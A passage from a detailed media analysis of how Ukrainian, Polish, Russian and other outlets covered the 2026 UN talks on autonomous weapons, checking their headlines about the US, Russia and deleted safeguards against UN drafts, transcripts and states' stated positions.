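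Other outlets made the US-Russian pairing itself the news. The Israeli site Ynet published *ברית מפתיעה* (2026) on 28 September. Its title means "A surprising alliance", which is a stronger claim than the summary's "jointly". The Russian site Lenta.ru's *Раскрыта неожиданная схожесть позиций России и США в военном ИИ* (2026), from 5 October, makes the weaker claim of an "unexpected similarity" between the two countries' positions. Vadim Kozyulin, a researcher at the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy, told the site that Moscow and Washington hold similar views on states' responsibility for using AI in armed conflict. Similar positions are easy to establish from public statements, while an alliance would need evidence of a deal. Both headlines present the pairing as surprising, which it isn't if the two states are merely large military powers that dislike restrictions.

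The phrase "the rest of the world" puts every other state in a single camp. It exaggerates, because the CCW has 126 members besides the US and Russia, and dozens of countries have never joined. Le Poidevin reported that a "majority of countries at the meeting" supported the draft, but that could have been barely more than half, and the others may have been lukewarm, silent or opposed. Spider's Web's "kontra" also implies that the other states were actively resisting the two powers, whereas Le Poidevin's phrase describes support for a text.

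The headline also leaves out states that sometimes side with Washington and Moscow. Human Rights Watch attributed the weakening to "certain states, including Russia and the United States", which suggests that others were involved. According to SIPRI, China and Israel were among the few states that joined them in insisting on the word "lethal" in the 2025 talks. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reports that Burundi, Israel and North Korea voted with the United States and Russia against a separate UN General Assembly resolution on military AI. These examples don't establish each state's position on the last night in September, but they give reason to doubt that exactly two countries opposed all the others.

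The headline has some basis in the Post report. Nicole van Rooijen complained there that two powers could block what the vast majority of states wanted, and the article's URL contains the words "weakened global effort". But the Post's phrase refers to damage the two countries did to a joint effort, and van Rooijen was describing a power that the consensus rule gives to any member. Spider's Web presented both as a conflict between two sides. This framing is odd for Polish readers because it puts Poland opposite its most important ally.

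### gram.pl and other European versions

The Polish gaming site gram.pl published its version at 19:30 on 28 September. Petryszyn (2026), *AI na polu bitwy bez kontroli człowieka?*, begins much like Gajewski's article, with the remark that many people know AI only as a curiosity for making silly videos or doing homework. But the headline ("AI on the battlefield without human control? The US and Russia have struck out the safeguards") names both states and what they did. Like UNN's headline, it hedges about the loss of human control but states the deletion as fact.

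The first sub-heading is the quotation about death by a thousand cuts, and Petryszyn goes almost directly to the deleted passages. He names the Post and links to its article. He also repeatedly marks the claims as second-hand, using the same "mieli" construction that Gajewski used for the chatbot in Iran, and the caption under an AI-generated picture includes "rzekomo" ("allegedly"). The gram.pl article is thinner than the Spider's Web one, but it describes the safeguards sooner and more clearly.

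Spider's Web is cautious about sources but still makes ordinary mistakes. Petryszyn places the talks at a UN "assembly", and the page's description places them at a UN "council", but they were a meeting of CCW members. He also writes that the deleted provision "absolutely" required human participation, which is vaguer and more sweeping than a duty to review targets. His anonymous source speaks of a thousand "small cuts", which doesn't settle whether the word "paper" in the Ukrainian versions of the quote came from the Post.

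Petryszyn ends with the AI companies, whereas Gajewski started with them. He recalls a former OpenAI and Anthropic employee who described researchers' fear that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He then cites a warning from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that badly managed AI could threaten all humanity, and Trump's refusal to slow the technology down. His only link between these warnings and Geneva is that they came in the same period. A weapon hitting the wrong house is a different danger from an AI system escaping its makers, and a rule requiring people to check targets would do little about the second.

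Tags alone would give the wrong idea of which of these two Polish articles discusses the war in Ukraine. Gajewski discusses it in Spider's Web, but the article has no tags for Russia, the UN or weapons, while gram.pl's article has all three and doesn't mention the war.

In Russia, Rossiyskaya Gazeta filed its 27 September item under a running topic called "Russia and the USA", treating a UN negotiation as an episode in relations between the two countries. After listing the deletions, the item cites a remark by António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, that states must cooperate on AI even amid geopolitical rivalry. It adds no comment, though Guterres was not talking about cooperation to remove safeguards.

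A Croatian newspaper later used nearly the same opposition as Spider's Web. Leskovar (2026), in *Amerikanci i Rusi spremaju se zajedno srušiti prijelomni svjetski dogovor*, published in Jutarnji list on 16 November, describes Americans and Russians preparing to bring down a landmark "world agreement" together. The one-line summary, however, adds Israel to the states pushing for a softer approach, so the article does not present the US and Russia as the only two.

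### The four main outlets side by side

Of the four main outlets, only Spider's Web named neither state in its headline, and only Spider's Web did not say who might die. Gajewski's article refers to "death" in the abstract, while UNN and Glavcom warned of civilian casualties. The table covers UNN's headline and summary, and Spider's Web's article up to the start of its list of deletions.

| | Focus | UNN | Glavcom | Spider's Web |
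|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actor | The US and Russia | The US and Russia | The US and Russia | "Two countries" in the headline; the US and Russia "jointly" in the summary |
| Verb for what they did | "Opposed" | "Weakened" | "Changed" | None in the headline; "weakened" in the summary |
| Victim | People whose lives machines might decide on | Civilians | Civilians | Nobody specific |
| Remedy | A binding treaty with clear rules | None | A binding treaty, with earlier weapons bans as precedent | None |
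| War in Ukraine | One closing link | None | Two paragraphs, plus links | One paragraph, as an example of how war has changed |

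## The headlines checked against the UN text and states' positions

In their headlines, the outlets made claims about what happened to the UN draft, what machines may now do and which states took which side. All of these claims can be checked against drafts, transcripts and campaigners' tallies. The outlets were most accurate about the direction of the change and least accurate about what kind of document had changed.

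### The drafts before and after

The expert group (GGE on LAWS) worked on what its chair, Robert in den Bosch, called a rolling text, which he revised after each round of talks. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) is the version of 18 December 2025. In den Bosch circulated a newer version on 5 June 2026 and made it the core of the draft report of 7 July. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) identifies by paragraph number the passages in the July draft that the ICRC wanted states to keep.

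In the week after the session, diplomats met again in Geneva to prepare the review conference, and many described what had been cut from the text before it was adopted. Their statements are in an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The transcript garbles several names, but its account of the cuts is fairly reliable because delegations with different aims listed the same ones. The table compares their accounts with the earlier drafts.

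| Subject | Before the session | Adopted text |
|---|---|---|
| Predictability | July: weapons must be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable | No mention |
| Effects that nobody can foresee | December and July: no use of a weapon whose effects in an attack "cannot be anticipated and limited" | No such prohibition |
| Ethics | December: "due regard for ethical considerations" | No mention |
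| Changes during a mission | December: no significant change to the mission's parameters without human intervention | No such requirement |
| Modified weapons | December: legal review after important modifications | No such requirement |
| Manufacture and transfer | December: states refrain from making or transferring weapons that cannot be used lawfully | No such paragraph |
| Human role | December: "human judgement and control" needed, with five measures to secure it | "Control and human judgment" needed, with fewer measures |
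| Responsibility | December: stays with states and people, never machines | The same |

UNN's verb, "weakened", fairly describes most of these rows. The Post's list, as NV relayed it, did not include what may be the most serious loss. The earlier drafts flatly prohibited the use of a weapon if its effects could not be foreseen and contained, whereas a duty to make weapons "predictable" leaves room to argue about how predictable is enough. Brazil and the ICRC both told the preparatory meeting that the prohibition was gone.

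Human Rights Watch described the text's remaining legal scope as international humanitarian law, while the chair and several delegations called it "international law applicable in armed conflict". Either way, the text barely covers the use of autonomous weapons outside war. The ICRC had warned in August that military autonomous weapons for attacking people could come to be used in policing, where human rights law permits force only as a last resort.

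The transcripts also help to date the cuts. On Thursday 3 September, In den Bosch presented a revised draft that still had the paragraph on predictability. He said he had clarified the paragraph instead of dropping it because it mattered to many delegations, although some others did not accept its terms as part of humanitarian law. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) records Brazil and Canada calling the draft a "landing zone" and Switzerland calling it the minimum it could work with. The paragraph therefore disappeared between Thursday and the early hours of Saturday, which fits the Post's account of a long last day behind closed doors.

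Brazil exaggerated, though, when it said that reliability, predictability and traceability had been in every earlier version. The December draft contained none of those words. It asked states to ensure, through testing and training, that the people responsible understood what a weapon could and could not do. The words entered or re-entered the text between December and June.

Whether the outcome counts as weak also depends on what it is compared with. Before September, CCW members had no agreed description of an autonomous weapon, and a reader who saw only the headlines would not guess that they now had one. In den Bosch, the chair, told the preparatory meeting that the adopted text was "a monumental result". Germany's delegate, after "a few nights rest", called it excellent given how far apart states had been. Both had reasons to be generous, especially the chair.

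### The duty to check targets

UNN's summary mainly reported that a requirement for a human to check targets before a strike had been deleted. The December draft contains no such requirement. It would be odd to include one, because the draft's definition of an autonomous weapon excludes weapons that wait for a person to approve each target.

Two passages in the December text of the GGE on LAWS come close to what the Post described. One required a person to assess what the law demanded, especially regarding what the weapon's targeting functions would do. It was in the same sub-paragraph as the reference to ethics, so a single deletion could explain two of the Post's three items. The other limited changes during a mission, and Norway described it after the session as human authorisation of changes to "mission and target parameters". The Post's sources may have meant either passage, or wording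 that delegations added during the summer or the final week.

Neither passage required a soldier to look at every target. A commander could have met the first by assessing in advance how the weapon would behave in a given area, and the second by setting the mission's limits before launch. If the Post's item was based on one of these passages, UNN's summary overstated how strong the lost safeguard was.

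Human review can also miss targeting errors. Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026) summarises a Guardian report of 6 November that mentioned the American bombing of a school in Minab, Iran, in February, which killed at least 175 people. Maven, an AI system, had contributed to the targeting, but neither it nor the people who reviewed its data flagged that the site had become a school.

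### Who wanted the cuts

Human Rights Watch and the Post both describe the US and Russia as leading the effort to weaken the draft, and nothing in the transcripts contradicts them. But other states had asked for some of the same changes in open session. Austria complained afterwards that "a few delegations", which it did not name, had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute.

Turkey set out its objections in eight numbered points on the opening day, according to a United Nations transcript. It did not want the text to go beyond humanitarian law. It objected to wording borrowed from Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on armed conflict that Turkey has not joined, and to the repeated use of "must" where earlier drafts had "should". It asked for the word "adequately" to be restored before the reference to predictability, but did not ask for that reference to be removed.

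Two days later Britain proposed dropping "traceable". According to the United Nations transcript of that meeting, the British delegate argued that engineers use the term for reconstructing how an AI system reached its output, and that "explainable" already covered this. She wanted to change "predictable" to "sufficiently predictable".

The chair himself removed the paragraph on manufacture and transfer on the Thursday, before the closed session began. He explained that some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language, while "should" risked diluting duties that states already had. Austria, Belgium and Brazil said they regretted the paragraph's removal. Ukraine had been among those who raised questions about it, because its delegate could not tell what standard the paragraph set.

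More than two states shaped the final text. Outlets that wrote "the US and Russia" named the states that, as far as outsiders can tell, pushed hardest, but left out others that wanted smaller cuts.

### What the text could and could not permit

Glavcom's headline reported "more freedom" for AI, and UNN's said that machines may get it. The draft was not legally binding, so it gave neither machines nor armies more freedom in law. On the opening day, In den Bosch told Turkey's delegate, "We are not making a legally binding instrument." France repeated on the Thursday that the text was not a treaty and that the group had no mandate to negotiate one.

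Before it would join the consensus, Turkey wanted it on the record that the text created no new legal obligations and did not "alter or expand" existing ones. It said this in a statement on the Friday evening, according to the United Nations transcript. A week later, Panama also said that the text was not binding, but concluded that nobody could therefore use its gaps to excuse indiscriminate attacks or escape responsibility for violations.

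Existing law places substantial duties on attackers, whatever weapon they use. The rule of distinction requires them to direct their fire at military targets, not civilians. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military gain. Precaution requires attackers to take feasible steps to spare civilians, including, under Additional Protocol I, doing everything feasible to verify that a target is military.

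Several of the deleted phrases largely restated international humanitarian law (IHL). The ban on unforeseeable effects applied "as required by IHL", and the ICRC had described it as putting the existing prohibition of indiscriminate attacks into practice. A speaker for Utrecht University, which took part as an observer, made a similar point about predictability. No treaty on armed conflict lists it as a separate requirement, but a commander who cannot foresee what a weapon will do cannot judge whether the civilian harm would be excessive. Commanders must still judge proportionality, so some need for predictability remains.

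The deletions are therefore less dramatic than the headlines suggested, but they could still do harm. Designers can't tell from general duties how much testing is enough, and the ICRC regretted that the adopted text only recalled principles and didn't give the operational guidance that developers and users need. A government's lawyers might also later cite the deletion as a sign that states had considered a duty of predictability and declined to recognise it. Turkey had already moved in that direction by stating that its acceptance of the text did not mean it regarded the wording as settled customary law.

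UNN's phrase "whom to attack" is also a problem, because even the July draft did not ban machines that target people. The ICRC called this gap a serious weakness and proposed a new paragraph forbidding any autonomous weapon triggered by a person's presence or approach. It also wanted to restore a limit, dropped before July, that allowed these weapons to target only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. It gave the example of a bus that carries soldiers for a while and then returns to civilian use, which a machine might still treat as a target. No headline mentioned that delegations had already weakened the text by dropping this limit, months before the September session.

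The draft's definition also limits which weapons the rules would cover. In den Bosch explained on the Friday evening that a weapon does not count as autonomous if the people planning the attack choose a particular target or formation. It does count if they choose only a category, such as tanks in general, and the machine selects which ones to hit. The rules would therefore not have covered a drone that steers itself into a vehicle its pilot has picked, however strictly states had worded the rest of the text.

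### The American and Russian case

The two governments gave partly overlapping reasons in public. On the Thursday, the American delegate described his task as technical. He said the text had to state legal principles correctly and make clear where it went beyond the law. After the session, the US praised the new definition and the paragraphs on control and human judgment as real advances. It said "the group simply needs more time" on questions such as how existing law applies to these weapons and when modified ones need review.

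The US argued against a treaty in a working paper of 4 November, which Edwards (2026) quotes in the Newsweek article *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*. It proposed five more years of work towards a non-binding instrument. The US argued that states could adopt non-binding rules faster, update them as technology changed, and avoid having one law for countries that ratified a treaty and another for those that did not. It also disputed the premise that autonomous weapons are especially dangerous to civilians, arguing that "appropriate use of autonomous functions can enhance the implementation of existing prohibitions" and that states should not hamper innovation that helps to spare civilians.

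Russia's delegate was blunter, telling the preparatory meeting that humanitarian law fully applies to weapons with AI and that "we do not see any convincing arguments" for additional restrictions or prohibitions. He claimed that autonomous weapons had big advantages and could reduce harm. On human control, he said that "specific forms and methods of such control should be left up to states". Russia thus accepted the principle of human control but refused to let an international text describe what it involves. It wanted the expert group to continue as "a forum for discussions".

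The Russian researcher Vadim Kozyulin, speaking to Lenta.ru, defended the September edits in similar terms. He said the US and Russia were trying to remove value judgements from the document and align it with existing law, after some experts had filled it with human rights and ethical principles that blurred its content. He said everybody values human dignity, but asked how it could be turned into specific treaty provisions.

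His question is reasonable about ethics, since "due regard for ethical considerations" gives a commander little to act on. The argument also partly holds for the four technical terms, and Russia and the United States were not alone in making it. Britain's delegate noted that "predictable", "explainable" and "traceable" have no distinct legal meaning, and Australia wanted a qualifier such as "adequately" before such words for much the same reason.

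It works much less well for the ban on unforeseeable effects. That paragraph was tied to what humanitarian law already requires, so a government that considers existing law sufficient should have little difficulty restating it. Brazil complained that the adopted text fell short of recognising existing obligations. The Americans could answer that an inaccurate restatement is worse than none, and their call for more work on how the law applies suggests that this was their view. But that argument supports rewording the paragraph, which was instead removed entirely.

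### Two countries, a dozen, or half the members

The Spider's Web headline presented the dispute as two countries against the rest of the world. The closest thing to a count of the opponents is an estimate by van Rooijen, the director of Stop Killer Robots, who told Edwards that about a dozen states oppose a binding instrument, including the US, Russia and Israel. Her organisation has an incentive to keep that number low. Le Poidevin had reported in September that India and Turkey, like the US, preferred something closer to guidelines. Turkey confirmed this on the last evening, when it said that the group's work should not become a step towards a binding treaty.

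On the other side, the numbers vary with the question:

- Stop Killer Robots counts 130 countries that support a binding instrument in principle.
- Human Rights Watch counted 76 states ready to start negotiations after the September session, 70 of them CCW members.
- Fifty states, including Ireland, Brazil, Mexico, Italy, France and Germany, called on 22 October for a strict negotiating mandate, according to the Guardian report that Bot Mutiny summarises.

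By the campaign's own figures, roughly fifty of the UN's 193 members are in neither camp. The 70 CCW members ready to negotiate are a narrow majority, 55 per cent of the 128. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026) had counted 66, barely over half. The October call went further than a general wish for rules, which may explain why fewer states signed it. It asked for three negotiating sessions in 2027, 25 days in all, and a draft protocol by that year's annual meeting.

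The Guardian also reported that 163 states had voted in a UN General Assembly committee that they were ready to launch negotiations. That seems inconsistent with the other counts, since a campaign with 163 governments ready to negotiate would be unlikely to advertise "more than 70". The 163 states more likely voted for a resolution with softer wording, which states can support without committing to a treaty.

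Earlier General Assembly votes show that the American-Russian pairing is recent. The Assembly adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2023 by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions, and another a year later by 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions. Russia voted against both and the US voted for both. The US first joined Russia in voting against in 2025, so "two countries against the rest" would have been wrong about the 2023 and 2024 votes. These resolutions asked for reports and consultations and did not start treaty negotiations, so the early American votes don't prove that the US once wanted a ban.

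The headline omits a group of states between the opponents and the supporters. Singapore told the preparatory meeting that many regard a binding treaty as the gold standard, but that a premature one would achieve little if the states with the most capable weapons stayed out. Japan and South Korea wanted the major powers to take part in the process and did not call for a treaty. China asked for a "mutually acceptable mandate", which commits it to very little.

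Britain is the clearest example of a state with an intermediate position. It did not join the October call and has previously argued that existing law is sufficient. But Verity Coyle of Human Rights Watch told Reuters, in The Jerusalem Post's *Russia, United States expected to oppose placing limits on autonomous weapons*, that by mid-November Britain had joined France and Germany in proposing negotiations on an instrument whose legal status would stay open. France and Germany had also signed the stricter October call. The table groups states by what they said or joined between September and mid-November, so a state can appear in two columns for positions it took within a month.

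| Position | States |
|---|---|
| Against a binding instrument | US, Russia, Israel, Turkey; India leans the same way |
| For a mandate to negotiate | Brazil, Austria, Ireland, Norway, Mexico, South Africa, New Zealand, the Philippines and others |
| For negotiations with the legal status left open | Britain, France, Germany |
| For further work, without calling for a treaty | China, Japan, South Korea, Singapore |

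If the Post's sources are right about who cut the text, the headline is more accurate about the last night of the September session than about the wider dispute over a treaty. In that dispute, a dozen states are against most of the world, and several important states are undecided.

### Where Ukraine and Poland stood

At the September session, Ukraine defended wording that was later removed. On Wednesday 2 September, its delegate told the expert group that Ukraine supported keeping the criteria of predictability and reliability. He said any responsible user of such weapons "must necessarily be interested" in both, and that the paragraph reflected "ordinary common sense". He wanted tests to reproduce the actual conditions of use. He called it vital to keep the duty of legal review, including for modified weapons, and said Ukraine would not find it easy to accept the removal of entire paragraphs.

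Ukraine wanted stricter wording than the draft's on one point. The chair's text said that states "should" reduce bias in autonomous weapons, meaning skewed data and people's tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. Ukraine asked for "must", arguing that precautions in attack are "a duty, not an option".

Ukraine did not argue for a ban. On the opening day its delegate had said that judgment and control are "not absolute" and serve compliance with the law. He asked colleagues to consider the realities of armed conflict and realistic uses of autonomous weapons, and reminded them that an instrument works only if states are ready to accept it. He did not call for treaty negotiations in either speech. Ukraine was also not among the 39 CCW members listed in the joint statement Brazil read out that morning, which supported the draft as a basis for negotiations.

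On the deletions, Ukraine was part of "the rest of the world", but its statements left open its position on a treaty. Ukrainian newsrooms could have reported that their country's diplomat had publicly defended the safeguards that Russia and the US then helped to remove. Neither Kaduk's article in Focus nor Litvinova's in Glavcom mentions this, and neither do UNN's headline and summary. The Post report, at least in NV's full retelling, did not mention it either, and a writer working through a weekend night had little reason to search UN transcripts. But the omission left readers with a story about two great powers in which their own government had no part.

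Poland's position is harder to determine. It was not on Brazil's list either, although Germany, France, Italy, Hungary, Bulgaria and other EU members were. Ireland later said 47 states backed the statement, so Poland or Ukraine could have joined after the opening day. More than two dozen states spoke in the preparatory meeting's debate on autonomous weapons a week later, but neither Poland nor Ukraine did.

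Poland accepted the final text, but so did every other member, so its acceptance is weak evidence of what it wanted. A Polish reader of "two countries against the rest of the world" would naturally assume that Poland was among the rest. Gajewski's article, up to its list of deletions, does not give Poland's position, which could support or correct that assumption.

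## How the same outlets covered the November 2026 review conference

The CCW's review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November, seven weeks after the Post report. The Ukrainian and Polish newsrooms again worked largely from foreign reporting, but their main source was now Reuters. Wording repeated from September is therefore more likely to be a newsroom's own habit than something it took from the Post.

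UNN and Spider's Web covered the conference, as did InternetUA, which had accused the US and Russia of "sabotage" in September. News searches in Ukrainian and Russian found no coverage by Glavcom or Focus. One of the searches named Glavcom, so this is some evidence that Glavcom ignored the conference, but very little evidence about Focus.

### What the states decided

The conference was due to end on Friday 20 November but ran into the early hours of Saturday. According to The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026), based on copy from the Belgian agency Belga, the chair, Julien Thöni, announced that the 128 participating states had agreed to start drafting an international instrument on autonomous weapons over the next two years.

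Reuters described the same decision less favorably. In *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026), a story that The News International published, it reported that the states had made "a pledge for further discussions" and that the agreement was "watered-down" because it left the legal status of any rules open. A diplomat from a country that wants new laws called the outcome "disappointing but could have been much worse".

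The earlier proposals help to explain that remark. The chair had suggested a two-year mandate to negotiate a legally binding protocol. The states kept that timetable but left open whether the result would be legally binding, as Britain, France and Germany had proposed. Supporters of a treaty lost the binding mandate, but the United States got neither the five years it had asked for nor a promise that the result would stay voluntary.

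Reuters reported that around 100 countries backed binding rules. If all of them were CCW members, that would be 78 per cent of the membership. In September, Human Rights Watch had counted 70 members as ready to negotiate. Support may have grown since then, or the larger figure may include states that support binding rules without insisting on immediate negotiations.

In *Россия, США и Израиль выступили против запрета «роботов-убийц»* (2026), the Russian daily Kommersant distinguishes seven states that wanted a protocol within a year (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) from several dozen more that generally favoured strict regulation. It also reports that "a number of other countries" joined Russia, the US and Israel in considering these demands premature and excessive.

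### The previews

*US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* (Le Poidevin, 2026) previewed the conference for Reuters. UNN published its version on the morning of 16 November and used a stronger verb in the headline, saying the two states "may block" the negotiations. The change is defensible because, under the consensus rule, a state that opposes a mandate can block it. But Le Poidevin also quoted two diplomats who thought a compromise was possible by the end of the week, and UNN's summary mentions the search for one. UNN also attributed this headline to "ЗМІ" ("media"), which it had not done in September.

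UNN filed the preview under "Війна в Україні" ("War in Ukraine"), after labelling its August item "World" and its September item "Slider". It later filed the result under "Politics". Since the label changed with every story about the same negotiations, UNN probably didn't choose "War in Ukraine" to frame the talks, and whoever was on duty may have just picked a label.

The article, which the aggregator Pressorg24 reposted in full in Russian, mentions Ukraine only once, citing Reuters for the claim that armies have already used semi-autonomous weapons with AI in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East. Reuters may also have encouraged the association with the war in Ukraine through its pictures. The Singapore daily The Straits Times (2026) illustrated Le Poidevin's story with a Reuters file photograph of a Ukrainian interceptor drone in flight.

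InternetUA took its preview from the agency UNIAN and ran it that afternoon as *Автономна зброя на фронті* (2026), "Autonomous weapons at the front". In the rest of the headline, the US and Russia "may oppose" limits, the same verb Reuters used. UNIAN or InternetUA added the front to the Reuters headline, while UNN added a consequence. The article contains no reporting from the front, but it mentions Ukraine twice. In the second mention, Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit concerned with the risks of AI, cited media reports that fully autonomous systems had been used in Ukraine for the first time.

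UNN, which filed the story under the war, also quoted Hehir but left out that remark, which linked the talks to the war most directly. Its editors would be unlikely to have cut it if they had wanted to present Geneva as a story about the front.

A day earlier InternetUA had published a much calmer preview, *В ООН обговорять обмеження та заборони на використання автономної зброї зі штучним інтелектом* (2026), whose headline says only that the UN will discuss restrictions and bans. InternetUA took the text from the Ukrainian outlet hromadske, which had taken it from the French agency AFP. It is the only one of the Ukrainian previews that explains at any length what an autonomous weapon is. Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde, a French researcher, says such weapons have existed for a long time and gives the example of an anti-personnel mine, which explodes when somebody steps on it. Jean-Marc Rickli of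 the Geneva Centre for Security Policy replies, in effect, that AI drones are different because they can choose targets that nobody specified in advance.

Rickli also calls the Geneva agenda "very narrow", since it leaves out most of what armies do with AI. The September coverage had made this unclear. The Post's examples from Iran and Gaza involved software that suggests targets to people, which is largely separate from weapons that select and attack targets themselves.

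InternetUA's two previews differ so much because two other newsrooms wrote them. Even the spelling varies by source, with "Russia" capitalized in the site's UNIAN texts but not in its report on the result, which came from the business site mind.ua. InternetUA's coverage is therefore better evidence of what circulated in the Ukrainian press than of one editor's view.

### Spider's Web revises its September picture

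Spider's Web published its article at 06:00 on 17 November, a day after the conference opened. Marcin Kusz wrote it; Maciej Gajewski had written the September article. The headline translates as "The machine itself will decide whom to kill. The powers don't want a ban on a terrifying weapon". It follows the site's two-sentence pattern but replaces September's "two countries against the rest of the world" with "the powers".

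"Mocarstwa" ("powers") is vaguer about numbers, so it is harder to fault. Kusz says Israel has reservations similar to those of the US and Russia, and describes the position of Britain, France and Germany between the two sides. He also explains the consensus rule, which Gajewski did not do before listing the deletions.

When Kusz links back to Gajewski's article, he describes its subject as a dispute between the US, Russia and "the remaining states". He writes that the two powers "contributed to" weakening the draft, whereas the September summary said they "jointly" weakened regulations. Kusz's wording is more accurate because it does not exclude the other delegations that had asked for cuts, though he may just have been summarising quickly.

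Kusz's headline is less careful. Nobody at the conference was voting on a ban, and Kusz writes that the states must first decide whether to start formal negotiations. In the summary line, "the UN" demands regulation, but the call came from the secretary-general, and the US and Russia are UN members too.

Spider's Web tagged the article with military drones, which it hadn't done in September. The tag fits the content, because Kusz explains in a sub-heading that an autonomous drone does not necessarily kill by itself, and he begins that part with drones that hold a course or follow an object somebody has already pointed out. mind.ua blurs this distinction in its report on the result by including kamikaze drones with a target-lock function among the weapons that worry critics.

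### Russia alone

At 16:04 on Friday 20 November, while the talks were still under way, Euronews's Russian edition published Simon Ormiston's *Россия блокирует консенсус ООН по началу переговоров о правилах ИИ-боевых роботов* (2026). The headline means "Russia is blocking UN consensus on starting negotiations on rules for AI combat robots". Euronews's Polish edition also named only Russia that day. The Russian version's web address contains the English words "Russia delays", so the translation may have introduced the harsher "blocking". "Delays" would have been more accurate in hindsight, because the states reached consensus within hours.

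Russia's actions that week explain the headline. *США, росія й Ізраїль виступили проти переговорів про обмеження розвитку «роботів-убивць»* (2026), mind.ua's report for InternetUA's readers, cites Euronews's account of them. Russia objected to the participation of observers, including the European Union and civil society groups, and the resulting deadlock pushed delegates into informal discussions. On Thursday it repeatedly demanded changes to parts of the final report unrelated to the main dispute. Before the conference, a senior Western diplomat told Le Poidevin that Russia planned to stop the EU from speaking.

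Neither mind.ua nor Reuters attributes similar tactics to the Americans. It is therefore fair to name Russia alone as obstructing the procedure, but "the US, Russia and Israel" more accurately describes who opposed binding rules. Reuters attributes the weak outcome to Russia's opposition in its first sentence and names the three states together shortly afterwards.

### "Blocked" and "agreed"

By the early hours of Sunday, UNN had reported the result as *США, росія та Ізраїль заблокували обмеження "роботів-убивць" на конференції ООН* (2026), "The US, russia and Israel blocked limits on 'killer robots' at a UN conference". The Polish agency PAP, in a dispatch carried by the Catholic daily Nasz Dziennik, reported that states had agreed to begin work. Ukrainian and Polish readers could have drawn opposite conclusions about the outcome.

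UNN's verb is based on the opposition to a binding mandate. Around 100 states wanted one and the chair had proposed one, but the conference ended without one because the US, Russia and Israel would not accept it. The word "limits" in the headline is less accurate, because no limits were up for adoption in Geneva. Even if the treaty's supporters had won, the result would only have been a negotiation. UNN was more exact in its preview, where it wrote that the two powers might block "negotiations on limiting" the weapons. In the summary of the later story, UNN wrote that the states could not agree and that discussions will continue until 2028, although the states had agreed to continue those discussions.

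The decision the conference adopted supports PAP's verb. All 128 states accepted it, including the three that UNN blamed. Belga uses almost the same phrase as PAP, "agreed on Saturday to begin work", and follows it with Thöni's announcement. "Begin" can mislead, since the same states had already been working on the subject for years. "Instrument" can also mislead, because diplomats use it for voluntary texts as well as treaties. Belga reduces that risk by adding that the deal fell well short of a binding ban.

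Both reports can be accurate because the conference dealt with two things, a binding mandate that failed and a looser one that passed. Under the consensus rule the same governments had a hand in both outcomes. They refused the first and then had to let the second through. Other outlets chose between these facts in their own ways:

| Outlet | Verb | Who acted | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNN | "Blocked" limits | The US, Russia and Israel | Discussions until 2028 |
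| InternetUA, from mind.ua | "Opposed" in the headline, "blocked" in the text | The US, Russia and Israel | Discussions until 2028, with no guarantee of binding rules |
| Kommersant | "Opposed" a ban | Russia, the US and Israel | The question waits until 2028 |
| The Brussels Times, from Belga | "Reaches agreement" | The UN | Two years of drafting |

The Ukrainian site Vesti-UA.net gave the gloomiest account. It headlined its report *Переговоры ООН об автономном оружии провалились* (2026), or "UN talks on autonomous weapons failed", and added in the headline that there are no rules for AI systems. That is wrong, because the law of armed conflict still applies. Below the headline, the site reported that all 128 states had failed to agree and had put the decision off for two years, without blaming any state in particular. AFP's report was among the most hopeful, and The New Indian Express published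 it as *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026).

### What Reuters accounts for

The clearest change since September is that the coverage names Israel as an opponent alongside the US and Russia. Nearly all of this change follows Reuters's coverage. Le Poidevin's preview named two states in the headline and three in the text, and UNN likewise named two in its headline and three in its summary. When Reuters's report on the result grouped the three together, UNN added Israel to its headline, which required no Ukrainian reporting on Israel's position.

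UNIAN's texts on InternetUA allow a fairly direct comparison for Ukraine, because the same agency supplied the same site both times. The September text, based on the Post's story, doesn't mention Ukraine, while the November preview, based on Reuters, mentions it twice. The Post used Iran and Gaza as examples, whereas Reuters included Ukraine among its examples and quoted Hehir on it. The mentions in the text therefore came from Reuters, but the words "at the front" in the headline did not.

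In Spider's Web, by contrast, Gajewski's earlier article brought up the war in Ukraine early on, but Kusz doesn't mention it anywhere in the diplomatic part of his. Kusz had an approaching decision to write about, so he may have had less need of the war to make the talks seem urgent.

Coverage of the conference barely mentioned the September deletions. UNN's preview and InternetUA's UNIAN text refer to them only in Hehir's prediction that the US and Russia would try to weaken any outcome, as they had in September. Neither lists the deleted safeguards, not even the human check on targets that was central to UNN's earlier summary. Reuters was reporting on a new decision, and the Ukrainian rewrites used only what it supplied.

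The Reuters story that mind.ua linked to has the words "states agree" in its address, and Geo News' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) uses the same verb. If UNN was working from that story, as its figure of 100 states and its date of 2028 suggest, its "blocked" turned a headline about agreement into one about obstruction. The Russian site Аргументы Недели ("Arguments of the Week") did the same on 22 November with *Reuters: Россия, США и Израиль заблокировали соглашение ООН по «роботам-убийцам»* (2026), in which Russia, the US and Israel "blocked" a UN agreement. That is further from the facts than UNN's version, because the conference had produced an agreement.

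The two Russian outlets, however, named Russia first, while UNN named the US first in both its November headlines, as Reuters had done in its preview. UNN kept all three states in the headline, although it could have cited Reuters's opening sentence to support blaming Moscow alone.

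## Whether the drone war explains what the outlets stressed

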